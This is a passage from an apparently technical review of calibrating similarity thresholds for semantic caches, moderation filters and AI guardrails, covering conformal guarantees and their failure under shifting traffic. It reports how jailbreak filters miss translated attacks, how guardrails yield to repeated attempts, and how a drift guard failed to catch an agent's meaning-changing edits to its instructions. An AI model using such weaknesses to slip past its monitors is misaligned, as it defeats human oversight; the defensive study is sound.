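In a test on 45,000 classification prompts, the cosine scores of right and wrong matches overlapped almost completely, with averages of 0.84 and 0.85. The best threshold varied between stored prompts, from 0.71 to 1.0. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each threshold comes from a small number of labels.

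For a stored prompt with threshold t and steepness γ, vCache estimates the probability that the stored answer is right for a new prompt with cosine s as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

This is again Platt scaling, with slope γ and offset −γt. The user chooses a maximum error rate δ. Let e be the probability that the cache ignores the stored answer and asks the language model. The cache makes a mistake only if it reuses an answer and that answer is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − p). Keeping this at or below δ requires

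e ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p)

If p is 0.98 or more, a δ of 2% lets the cache always reuse the answer. If p is 0.9, e must be at least 0.8, so the cache can reuse the answer at most 20% of the time. If p is 0.5, it can reuse the answer at most 4% of the time.

The true p is unknown, so vCache uses a pessimistic threshold from the confidence interval around t. At first the interval is wide, so the cache nearly always calls the model. After each call, vCache gains a label by checking whether the new answer is equivalent to the stored one. For long answers, a language model does this check. The guarantee assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape and that prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution.

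Schroeder and colleagues report error rates up to 26 times lower and hit rates (the share of prompts answered from the cache) up to 12.5 times higher than with fixed thresholds. A comparison on 60,000 chatbot prompts is more informative because it separates the effect of using a curve from the effect of using a different curve for each stored prompt.

| Method | Setting | Error rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
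| One fixed threshold | cosine 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% |
| One fixed threshold | cosine 0.98 | 4.1% | 53% |
| One curve for all prompts | error limit 3% | 2.5% | 26% |
| One curve for all prompts | error limit 5% | 4.3% | 45% |
| A curve for each stored prompt | error limit 2% | 0.5% | 41% |
| A curve for each stored prompt | error limit 5% | 2.0% | 54% |

A single curve for all stored prompts stayed within its error limits but did worse than a plain threshold, with fewer hits at about the same error rate. The improvement therefore came from fitting each stored prompt separately. The safety margin from the confidence intervals reduces the hit rate. Without them, separate curves had a hit rate of 68% at an error rate of 2.1%, but offered no guarantee and no way to choose the error rate.

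The error limit applies to all prompts, including those for which the language model generates a new answer. With a limit of 3%, the overall error rate was 1.1% and the hit rate 46%, so about 2.4% of the reused answers were wrong. "Wrong" here means only that the reused answer differs from the one the model would have generated. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a vCache-style cache against reference answers and found that 62% to 92% of its hits were incorrect, in line with the model's own accuracy on those questions. A moderation filter trained on another model's verdicts would likewise reproduce that model's mistakes.

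A middle option between a single threshold and one per prompt is to set a threshold for each category of query. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes a cache that does this, though without a limit on the error rate.

A moderation filter could copy vCache by sending uncertain matches to human reviewers and using their decisions to update a curve for each forbidden example. This is harder than caching because human review costs money, whereas a cache gets its labels from model calls that would have been needed anyway. Violations may also be rare even among close matches. In one vCache test, the stored prompt with the most labels had 42. If one in 100 messages near a forbidden example is a violation, a sample of 42 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

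Separate curves also can't help when right and wrong matches for the same stored prompt have the same score. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a favourable review of a crime drama whose nearest stored prompt is an unfavourable review of a similar drama. The method keeps vCache's decision rule but replaces the single cosine with a comparison of separately embedded segments, which increases the hit rate at the same error limit.

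### A fixed threshold in another language

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tests a moderation filter based on cosine similarity with prompts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The filter compares each prompt with 13,811 English jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a language model to ignore its safety rules) and blocks the prompt if the highest cosine reaches a threshold. The team translated the English test prompts into the other three languages with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model.

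One experiment varied the size of the list. It appears to have used a single loose threshold for every size, because thresholds chosen separately to limit false alarms would have produced lower and more similar false-alarm rates.

| Test prompts | Attacks caught, quarter of the list | False alarms, quarter of the list | Attacks caught, full list | False alarms, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.8% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
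| Russian (Google) | 77.1% | 32.8% | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Chinese (Google) | 74.4% | 32.0% | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Arabic (Google) | 66.2% | 27.3% | 83.5% | 45.8% |
| Arabic (M2M100) | 52.0% | 15.6% | 69.9% | 29.0% |

Translation lowered the similarity of both attacks and harmless prompts to the English list, so the filter missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. With the full list, the filter caught 83.5% of the attacks when Google translated them into Arabic but 69.9% when M2M100 did. One threshold for Arabic may therefore not suit all Arabic text, and text written by native speakers could differ from both translations. The longer list also increased false alarms in every language, as expected when the score is a maximum over more items.

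Alanova and colleagues also chose a stricter threshold of 0.66 on English validation data, aiming for about 1% false alarms. They report that it kept false alarms within strict limits in most translated settings. But if translation lowers all scores, a threshold set on English will tend to raise fewer false alarms in other languages and also miss more attacks.

Choosing a separate threshold for each language, to keep false alarms at 1% or less on the validation data, did not make the filter equally effective across languages or kinds of attack. The share of attacks it caught varied far more with the kind of attack than with the language. With the encoder BGE-M3, it caught 91.9% of English attacks in a test set of stereotyped jailbreaks and 78.5% to 87.7% of the translated ones. In a more varied set of unsafe prompts, it caught 3.3% in English and at most 6.4% in any translation.

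Tacheny's tests of six encoders had already shown that the same cosine can mean different things on different encoders. Here, large gaps between encoders remained even when each had its own threshold. On a test set from the same source as the English list, BGE-M3 caught 25.6% of English attacks and a multilingual version of E5 caught 24.4%. On the M2M100 Chinese translations, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% and E5 only 4.8%.

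### When the threshold fails and when the score fails

When a threshold fails on new data, a different threshold will fix the problem only if the score still ranks violations above harmless cases. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse a misplaced threshold with a score that no longer separates the two groups. The translated jailbreaks show some of both problems. On the stereotyped set, the AUROC fell from 0.993 in English to between 0.847 and 0.884 in translation, while on the varied set it was about 0.6 in every language, including English.

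One way to fix the threshold is to replace each score with its rank among harmless cases from the same source. For example, a message could count as suspicious if it scores higher than 99% of harmless messages in its own language. *Unimodal Shortcuts* tests this method on image-and-text detectors. The ranking has to use each source's own cases, because rescaling the new scores and the old threshold by the same amounts leaves every decision unchanged, as happened in an early version of the study.

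When violations are rare, an operator can apply this repair with hardly any labels. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a violation, and the filter flags the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic in each language. It flags 1,000 of every 100,000 messages, and at most 100 of those are violations, so its false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1%. The method controls only the false-alarm rate. It can't show whether the flagged messages include all 100 violations or none.

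*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, checks whether one threshold suits several data sources. For each source, it finds the threshold that would produce the same false-alarm rate, then reports how widely these thresholds vary. If they vary little, one threshold keeps false-alarm rates about equal across sources. The probability that a flag is correct can still differ between sources, because it also depends on the base rate of violations and the share of violations caught.

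### Trained classifiers have the same problem

Like cosine similarity thresholds, thresholds for classifiers trained on safety labels fail to carry over from one dataset to another. *Legilimens* (2024) reports tests of OpenAI's moderation service on eight datasets. On one, the service missed 0.8% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 55.3% of harmless ones. On another, it missed 62.4% and wrongly flagged 0.1%. An operator who knew only one of these results would have badly misjudged the other, though the service has probably changed since and the datasets do not all define harm the same way.

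Language has a large effect too. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained hate-speech classifiers on one language at a time and tested each on 14 languages. The English classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96 on English, 78 on French and 69 on German. The Chinese classifier scored 38 on Arabic. These scores don't show whether a new threshold would have restored performance on the other languages.

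Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested thresholds and calibration curves on new data. They asked seven models that can read images whether an input was unsafe, and used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. They chose thresholds on one benchmark to limit false alarms to 5%, then applied them to a second benchmark. The average false-alarm rate there was above 5% for every method, with or without calibration.

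The calibration curves were also less accurate on the second benchmark. With a single well-chosen prompt, the average ECE rose from 0.042 on the first benchmark to 0.133 on the second. When the scores from 15 differently worded prompts were averaged before fitting the curve, it rose from 0.049 to 0.097. Both methods still did better on the second benchmark than the uncalibrated average of the 15 prompts, which had an ECE of 0.163, so a curve fitted on another dataset can be better than none.

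The share of unsafe test inputs was similar on the two benchmarks, 38% on the first and 43% on the second, so the base rate doesn't explain the loss. Always predicting 40.3%, the unsafe share of the training data, would give an ECE of 0.027 on the second benchmark, but it wouldn't separate safe images from unsafe ones.

### Why the lack of a universal threshold doesn't rule out calibration

The right threshold varies with the query, rule, language and encoder, so a cosine similarity of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. This variation alone doesn't show that the scores can't be calibrated as probabilities.

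The evidence supports the claim that thresholds vary, but this doesn't rule out calibration. A probability of violation always refers to some population, and the calibration curve only has to be right for that population. Each rule or language can have its own curve. vCache uses a separate curve for each stored prompt, and Salvador and colleagues used one for each of 100 clusters of face embeddings. If varying thresholds ruled out calibration, they would rule it out for trained moderation classifiers too.

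The argument is much stronger when there are no labels. A vendor that ships a default threshold doesn't know its customers' rules or traffic. An operator who adds a new rule has no labelled cases for fitting a threshold, and one who expands into a new language may have no reviewers who can read it. Unlabelled traffic is enough to control the false-alarm rate, but the probability that a flagged message breaks the rule is unknown until someone labels a sample.

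An operator with only a few labels can fit one slope for all rules and a separate offset for each, which for 20 rules means estimating 21 numbers instead of 40. The theory of contrastive training gives this some support, because the query-dependent constant changes only the offset. But that theory concerns the probability that two texts were paired in training, so the slope for violations could still differ between rules. A few hundred labelled cases from the two or three busiest rules would show whether those rules can share a slope.

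## What conformal prediction guarantees and when the guarantee fails

Some operators only need to keep one kind of error below a limit, for example by missing at most 5% of violations, and don't need a probability for every message. Conformal prediction can set a threshold that meets this limit, using a sample of labelled violations and their cosines. It needs no calibration curve and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Its guarantee does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new cases together would not change their joint distribution.

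### Setting the threshold by rank

Suppose reviewers have labelled 199 violations. The operator sorts their cosines and sets the threshold at the 10th lowest, so the filter flags every message that scores at or above it. A new violation then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

This follows from where the new violation's score ranks among all 200 scores, its own and the other 199. When no two scores are equal, the new violation falls below the threshold only if its score is among the ten lowest. Under exchangeability, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so this happens with probability 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower the probability, because the filter also flags a message whose score equals the threshold.

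*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies the same rule to filters that check a robot's planned actions. With n labelled violations and a limit of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k has to be at least 1, n has to be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 19 for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With only 18 labelled violations, even the lowest score is too high a threshold for the 5% limit, because a new violation has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of scoring below it.

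The operator has to choose the encoder and the reference items before looking at these scores. The guarantee would fail if the operator tried ten encoders on the same 199 violations and kept the one with the best threshold, because that choice favours an encoder that happened to do well on those cases.

Conformal prediction doesn't require the score to resemble a probability. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets conformal thresholds directly on the distance between two embeddings.

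### Averages over samples and groups

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the samples of 199 violations that reviewers might have labelled. The threshold from any one sample can have a higher miss rate. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the miss rate exceeds 5% for about 46% of samples and exceeds 7% for about 10% of them.

An operator who wants more confidence in a particular threshold can lower it. Setting it at the 6th lowest score keeps the miss rate at or below 5% for about 94% of samples. At 90% confidence, this stronger guarantee requires at least 45 labeled violations, compared with 19 for the weaker one.

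The guarantee also applies only to the average across kinds of violation. Suppose 90% of violations are spam and 10% are threats, and the filter misses 2% of the spam and 32% of the threats. It still meets the limit because it misses 5% of violations overall.

A separate threshold for each group fixes this, provided that each group has enough labelled violations. With the minimum of 19 per group, the thresholds are unreliable, and about 14% of samples of that size give a threshold that misses more than 10% of violations. Using 199 per rule for 20 rules would require 3,980 labelled violations.

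### How many harmless messages the filter flags

The guarantee limits missed violations but not false alarms. Even random scores would satisfy a 5% limit on misses, because the filter would flag about 95% of all messages, harmful or not.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't give the probability that a flagged message is a violation. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a violation and the filter misses 5% of violations. If the filter also flags 1% of harmless messages, 8.7% of its flags are correct, but if it flags 40% of them, only 0.24% are correct.

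The number of false alarms depends on how well the embeddings separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues measured this separation by grouping similar situations and actions into cells and calculating the share of safe actions whose cell also contained an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data.

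One study compared three filters for a visual navigation task, all with the same conformal limit on misses. The filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap and refused the fewest safe actions. This suggests that a general-purpose text encoder may cause more false alarms than one trained on violations, even at the same limit on misses.

An operator can also use conformal prediction to limit false alarms, by calibrating on harmless messages. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for filters that detect phishing and spam. For a new email with score s, they compute

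p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails scoring s or higher) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of legitimate calibration emails. If 9 of 1,999 score at least as high as the new email, p is 10/2,000, or 0.005. By the same rank argument as before, a new legitimate email has at most a 1% chance of getting a p of 0.01 or less, so a filter that flags those emails keeps false alarms at 1% on average.

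This p measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email. Bista and colleagues state that it is not the probability of phishing.

The experiment applied the method to scores from three language models, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a false-alarm limit of 1%. The table compares the method with the usual approach of choosing a threshold on a separate validation set.

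| Model | False alarms, usual → conformal | Phishing and spam caught, usual → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

All the conformal thresholds met the limit, but GPT-4o's threshold caught far fewer bad emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores and Claude only eleven, so large groups of emails shared a score and no threshold could split a group.

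These ties probably also explain why the usual threshold did so badly with Claude. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to distinguish a 4% false-alarm rate from a 1% rate. Cosine scores rarely tie, so a cosine filter's gain would probably be closer to BERT's small gain.

In a simulation where 2% of emails were phishing or spam, with BERT, 77.6% of the conformal filter's flags were correct, compared with 70.7% for the usual threshold. Both filters had false-alarm rates below 1%, yet more than a fifth of each filter's flags were wrong.

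### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors of different sizes. The operator gives each error a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a missed threat and 0.2 for missed spam. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on the average loss. With 199 violations and an α of 5%, the total loss can be at most 9. If every miss counts as 1, that allows nine misses and gives the same threshold as before. With the lower loss for spam, it could allow five missed threats and twenty missed spam messages.

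The extra 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown. If the operator knew all n + 1 losses, the highest threshold that kept their average within α would also keep the new case's expected loss within α, because under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Assuming the worst possible loss for the new case can only lower that threshold, so the proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss.

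*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that operates a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the agent carries out only those that score at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones.

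With a limit of 1%, the formula used by Feng and colleagues guarantees that, on average, harmful executed actions make up no more than 1% of all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the agent carries out only a tenth of the proposed actions, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. Feng and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they describe the limit as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average.

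A limit of this kind is also weak when violations are rare. If fewer than ten of the 999 labelled actions are harmful, the agent can carry out every action and still meet the 1% limit. A moderation filter for rare violations should therefore limit the share of violations it misses, as in the example with 199 labels.

### A guardrail with a certified miss rate

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply similar statistics to guardrails in which a language model reads each input and answers "block" or "allow". The model gives no score on which to set a threshold, so Jawad and colleagues look for a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that keeps missed attacks below a limit and lets through as many harmless inputs as possible.

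A candidate prompt is certified if an upper confidence bound on its true miss rate, computed from the number of attacks it misses in a labelled sample, is within the limit. Testing many prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. To keep the total error probability at 10% with 20 candidates, each prompt is tested at an error probability of only 0.5%. If the limit is 10% missed attacks, even a prompt that misses none needs at least 51 labelled attacks to pass.

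A second method, CRISP, generates new prompts based on earlier test results. This could overfit the labelled attacks, so CRISP restricts the information about them that the search can use. The table shows CRISP's results on BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in documents such as emails and web pages.

| Limit on missed attacks | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless inputs allowed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless inputs allowed |
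|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its miss-rate limit on new test cases, on this dataset and three others. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while the fixed pool of 20 candidates contained none in 4 of them. With GPT-4o mini, the guardrail blocked 42% of harmless inputs to meet the tightest limit, 10%, which is still a high miss rate for a security filter.

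The guarantee assumes that future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled sample. It doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks or an attacker who keeps trying. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 14 attempts has about a 51% chance of getting through.

Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately, counting an attack as successful if any of up to 100 queries got through. A prompt written by GEPA, a method that optimises average performance, missed 80% of attacks. The CRISP prompt with a 10% limit missed at most 7%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one model, and the guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

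### When new traffic differs from the labelled cases

Exchangeability can fail before the filter goes live if the violations used to set the threshold aren't a random sample. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, reviewers have to read about 199,000 random messages to find 199 violations. They could find them much faster among messages with high cosines, but the sample would then contain too few low-scoring violations, and the threshold would be too high. Harmless messages are plentiful, so setting a limit on false alarms takes much less reviewing than setting a limit on misses.

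Traffic can also change after calibration. When Bista and colleagues calibrated their BERT filter on legitimate email from Enron and tested it on legitimate email from another collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, against a limit of 1%. They note that the rate can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new email, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If a new kind of email makes up 5% of legitimate traffic and the rest stays the same, the false-alarm rate could therefore reach 6%.

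*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* gives a much more severe example. It tests semantic caches with a limit on the share of all queries that get a wrong reused answer. One cache checks every answer during the first 10% of queries, uses conformal risk control to set a single cosine threshold, and then keeps it.

In five runs on a stream of 45,000 classification queries sorted by class, this cache made 11.38 to 12.53 times as many errors as its 1% limit allowed. It reused answers for about 62% of queries, so roughly a fifth of the reused answers were wrong. The early queries came from only some of the classes, and a threshold that was safe for those classes was far too low for later ones.

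The study tested methods on five streams of queries, three in random order and two whose content changed over time, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A method passed one of the 15 combinations only if every run stayed within the limit.

| Method | Combinations passed, out of 15 | Worst error, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cosine of 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 |
| Fixed cosine of 0.98 | 9 | 8.0 |
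| Fixed cosine of 0.99 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Conformal threshold, set once | 12 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 |

The conformal threshold passed every test on the shuffled streams, as expected from the theory, and failed only on the sorted stream, at all three limits. Most real traffic probably changes less abruptly than a stream sorted by class, but an operator can't assume that it will behave like a shuffled stream.

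The fixed thresholds did not depend on the limit. With a cosine threshold of 0.97, the cache reused answers for 66% of chat prompts but only 0.3% of queries in a stream that mixed several datasets. vCache, which fits a separate curve for each stored prompt, failed once, on the sorted stream with a 2% limit.

Surplus, the study's own method, estimates the risk of each reuse and allows the least risky ones first. It keeps a running count of errors and becomes stricter when the count exceeds the limit. On the shuffled streams, it reused 40% more answers than vCache. Its perfect record in testing is not a mathematical guarantee, because it can become stricter only after errors have occurred.

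Weighting can correct for some changes. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that are more common in live use than in the labelled sample. This works if actions within each app stay the same, but it can't help with an app or a kind of attack that is missing from the sample.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested thresholds on 16 transfers to new data. Both a fixed conformal threshold and one that adjusted over time exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those it withheld, stayed within the limit in all 16.

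The paper also proves that if a system learns outcomes only for the outputs it releases, no method can guarantee a limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing. Many moderation filters have a similar gap in their labels, because reviewers mostly see the messages that the filter flags.

### Counting errors with random audits

Surplus fills this gap by checking a random 20% of the answers that it would otherwise reuse. For each of these queries, it asks the language model for a new answer and records whether the stored one would have been wrong. If A of the audited answers are wrong, it estimates the number of wrong answers that it actually served as

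A × (1 − φ) / φ

where φ is the share audited. With φ = 0.2, each error found in an audit stands for four that reached users.

This estimate is unbiased for any order of queries. When a query's stored answer is wrong, the cache audits it with probability φ, which adds (1 − φ)/φ to the estimate, and serves the wrong answer with probability 1 − φ, which adds 1 to the true count. Both the estimate and the true count therefore rise by 1 − φ on average. This holds as long as the cache chooses audits at random, without regard to whether the answer is wrong, even if topics change or the risk model is inaccurate.

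The estimate can still be off by chance. If 125 stored answers are wrong, the cache serves about 100 of them, and the difference between the estimate and the true count has a standard deviation of about 22. Each audit also requires a model call, although Surplus still reused more answers than vCache after counting those calls.

Moderators can count missed violations in the same way, by reviewing a random sample of the messages the filter lets through. This takes many reviews when violations are rare. If one message in 1,000 is a violation and the filter misses 5% of them, only about one unflagged message in 20,000 is a violation, so finding ten takes about 200,000 reviews.

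Reviewing more messages just below the threshold helps, as long as every unflagged message has a known chance of selection. If reviewers check one in ten of the messages just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the other unflagged messages, each violation they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimated total of missed violations remains unbiased, but a single violation found in the second group raises it by 1,000.

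### A guarantee is relative to its labels

A limit on errors applies to errors as the labels define them. vCache limits only how often its answers disagree with the language model's, so it can meet that limit even if most of its answers are wrong.

*Many Steps into One* tested a re-implementation of vCache on questions that required several steps of reasoning over a database whose facts changed during the test. Without a cache, Qwen3-8B answered 37.9% of the questions correctly. With the cache and an error limit of 2%, accuracy was 37.7% and the number of model calls fell by about 12%. The error limit applies to disagreement with the model, so it can at most keep accuracy close to the model's own.

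The choice of judge also affects how many answers can be reused. When the Surplus study used a larger language model instead of a small one to judge whether reused answers were correct, Surplus and vCache reused only 44% to 62% as many answers under the same limits. The larger judge was stricter, so both methods had to be more selective to stay within the same 1% limit. On search queries, human reviewers were also stricter than the benchmark's labels.

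*C-SafeGen*, by Kang, Chen and Li, has the same problem. It describes a system that limits the risk of harmful text from a language model, and in tests with a 10% limit, every certified configuration stayed below that limit. However, the paper defines risk as a guardrail model's estimate that the text is unsafe, and the same kind of guardrail decides during generation which passages to discard and rewrite. If the guardrail mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the system can release the answer and also count it as low risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail.

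Human labels have the same effect in a moderation filter. If reviewers don't recognise a coded insult, messages containing it never enter the sample of 199 violations, and the filter can miss all of those messages while staying within its 5% limit.

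## Whether resemblance to forbidden text is evidence of a violation

A calibration curve puts scores on a better scale, but it can't add information that the scores never contained. A score is evidence of a violation if its likelihood ratio differs from 1, and by that standard resemblance to forbidden text usually is evidence, because most harmless messages have nothing to do with the forbidden subject. The case against cosine filters is narrower:

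1. A filter should act on the chance that a message breaks the policy.
2. The cosine between two texts depends mainly on their wording and topic.
3. Two texts can share wording and topic even though only one of them breaks the policy.
4. A calibrated cosine can therefore be accurate on average and uninformative in the cases that the filter exists to decide.

A filter can have excellent test results and still fail to separate violations from harmless messages on the same subject. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages concern a forbidden subject, and that 100 of those 1,000 are the only violations. Suppose also that every message on the subject has a cosine of 0.8 and every other message has a cosine of 0.3. A score of 0.8 then raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 10%, and the AUROC is 0.995. But among the 1,000 messages on the subject, the score ranks violations no better than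 chance. A filter that blocks messages with a violation probability above 20% would block nothing, and one with a 5% threshold would block nine harmless messages for every violation.

This is acceptable for a filter that only selects messages for human review, because reviewers would find one violation in every ten messages they read instead of one in every thousand. The argument matters most for filters that block messages or approve actions without review.

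### Wording and meaning

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares several sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder. "Global warming is a hoax" had a higher cosine similarity (0.81) than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

One example proves little, and even a larger collection can mislead, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured the overlap between two texts as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. A test set with only these two kinds of pair can't show whether an encoder responds to the wording or to the meaning.

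Frias therefore wrote four variants of each original text, with the same or the opposite meaning, in similar or different words. The two tasks were to decide whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Each task had ten originals, which makes 80 pairs in total. Frias scored the pairs with nine encoder configurations, built from seven encoders.

| Comparison | AUROC, lowest to highest |
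|---|---|
| Similar against different wording, with meaning held fixed | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same against opposite meaning, with wording held fixed | 0.440–0.815 |
| Restatements in new words against reversals in similar words | 0.000–0.040 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement, which happened in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task. With wording held fixed (the middle row), the median AUROC was about 0.73 on both tasks, so a typical configuration did respond to meaning in the right direction, but much less than to wording. The first row partly reflects the extreme contrast between the texts. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed less, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

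Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, ran a much larger test of 19 encoders, using 900 English sentence pairs from a paraphrase collection built by scrambling words, with the true and false paraphrases matched for word overlap. Most of the encoders had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best had 0.70. On pairs of user questions, also matched for overlap, three of these encoders scored between 0.81 and 0.83. Deng's explanation is that duplicate questions share a topic, which embeddings capture, whereas the scrambled sentences don't differ in topic.

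Newer encoders have the same weakness in a milder form. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two recent encoders built from large language models. Both could distinguish a paraphrase from a sentence with a changed name almost perfectly, but they struggled when only an attribute had changed, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Rules often depend on such details, for example whether someone is making a threat or receiving one.

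The problem also affects filters that compare images with text. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, gave CLIP pairs of queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", and CLIP ranked photographs almost identically for both. For the "no" queries, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time, and versions of CLIP retrained to handle negation or composition reached at most 19.0%. The text embeddings contained a consistent signal for negation, but the named object dominated the score.

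A checker with the rule "advertisements with no age warning" would therefore probably give higher scores to advertisements that do have a warning. Alshehri and colleagues address this by estimating the probability p that the object is present and using 1 − p, which raised the 11.2% to 88.7%.

The second premise therefore needs a qualification, because cosine similarity responds strongly to wording and topic but more weakly to meaning. How weakly it responds to meaning depends on the encoder and on what changed between the texts.

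### A guard that never raised an alarm

The drift guard in Frias's audit was supposed to stop an agent from changing the meaning of its own instructions. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning and 15 faithful rewordings, and it raised no alarms. The harmful edits all had cosine similarities of at least 0.832, and the guard raises an alarm only when the score falls below 0.60.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the guard. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewordings approved, so guessing gives 0.5.

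On a set of 30 harmful and 10 faithful edits written by a separate session, using drift to detect harmful edits gave an AUROC of 0.267. Harmful edits usually changed the text less than faithful ones, so a guard that flagged small changes instead would have had an AUROC of 0.733. A calibration map that can only rise with drift would give almost every rewrite in such data the same probability. A map that could also fall would fit better, but it would depend on how these particular writers happened to reword the text.

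Frias also tested five thresholds from released software and vendor advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, on the 80 matched pairs. Across all encoders and tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. At its default setting, one framework's answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. None of the four software test suites that Frias read contained a pair of texts with similar wording that called for opposite decisions, which may be why nobody had noticed these errors.

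Three repairs that an engineer might try first did not survive a change of author. In this table 0.5 is chance.

| Repair | Guard's original test texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Fit a logistic curve to cosine and word overlap together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to detect contradictions | 0.831 | 0.533 |

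Frias had predicted that the logistic curve would pass. It failed because the word overlap of faithful rewordings differed between the two sets, ranging from 0.11 to 0.50 in the original texts and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the new ones. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples would have deployed a guard that performs at chance on other texts.

The audit is small. Each of the four kinds of pair has ten examples per task, one annotator supplied the labels, and one model generated all the texts as short instructions in a single style. Most of the separate estimates for meaning have confidence intervals that include chance level. The guard's failure is much more certain than the ranking of the encoders, since none of the 56 edits came near the alarm threshold. But Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

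### What better encoders and paired reading recover

In Frias's own results, the two best embedding configurations separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90 when both had the same high word overlap. These results contradict the broadest version of the argument, that embeddings can't tell a reversal from a paraphrase.

Using that ability in a filter is harder. The best thresholds for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. A filter could measure the overlap in wording and adjust its threshold, but that is essentially the logistic repair that failed on new texts. One of the two best encoders was also the replacement encoder that scored 0.433 in the guard.

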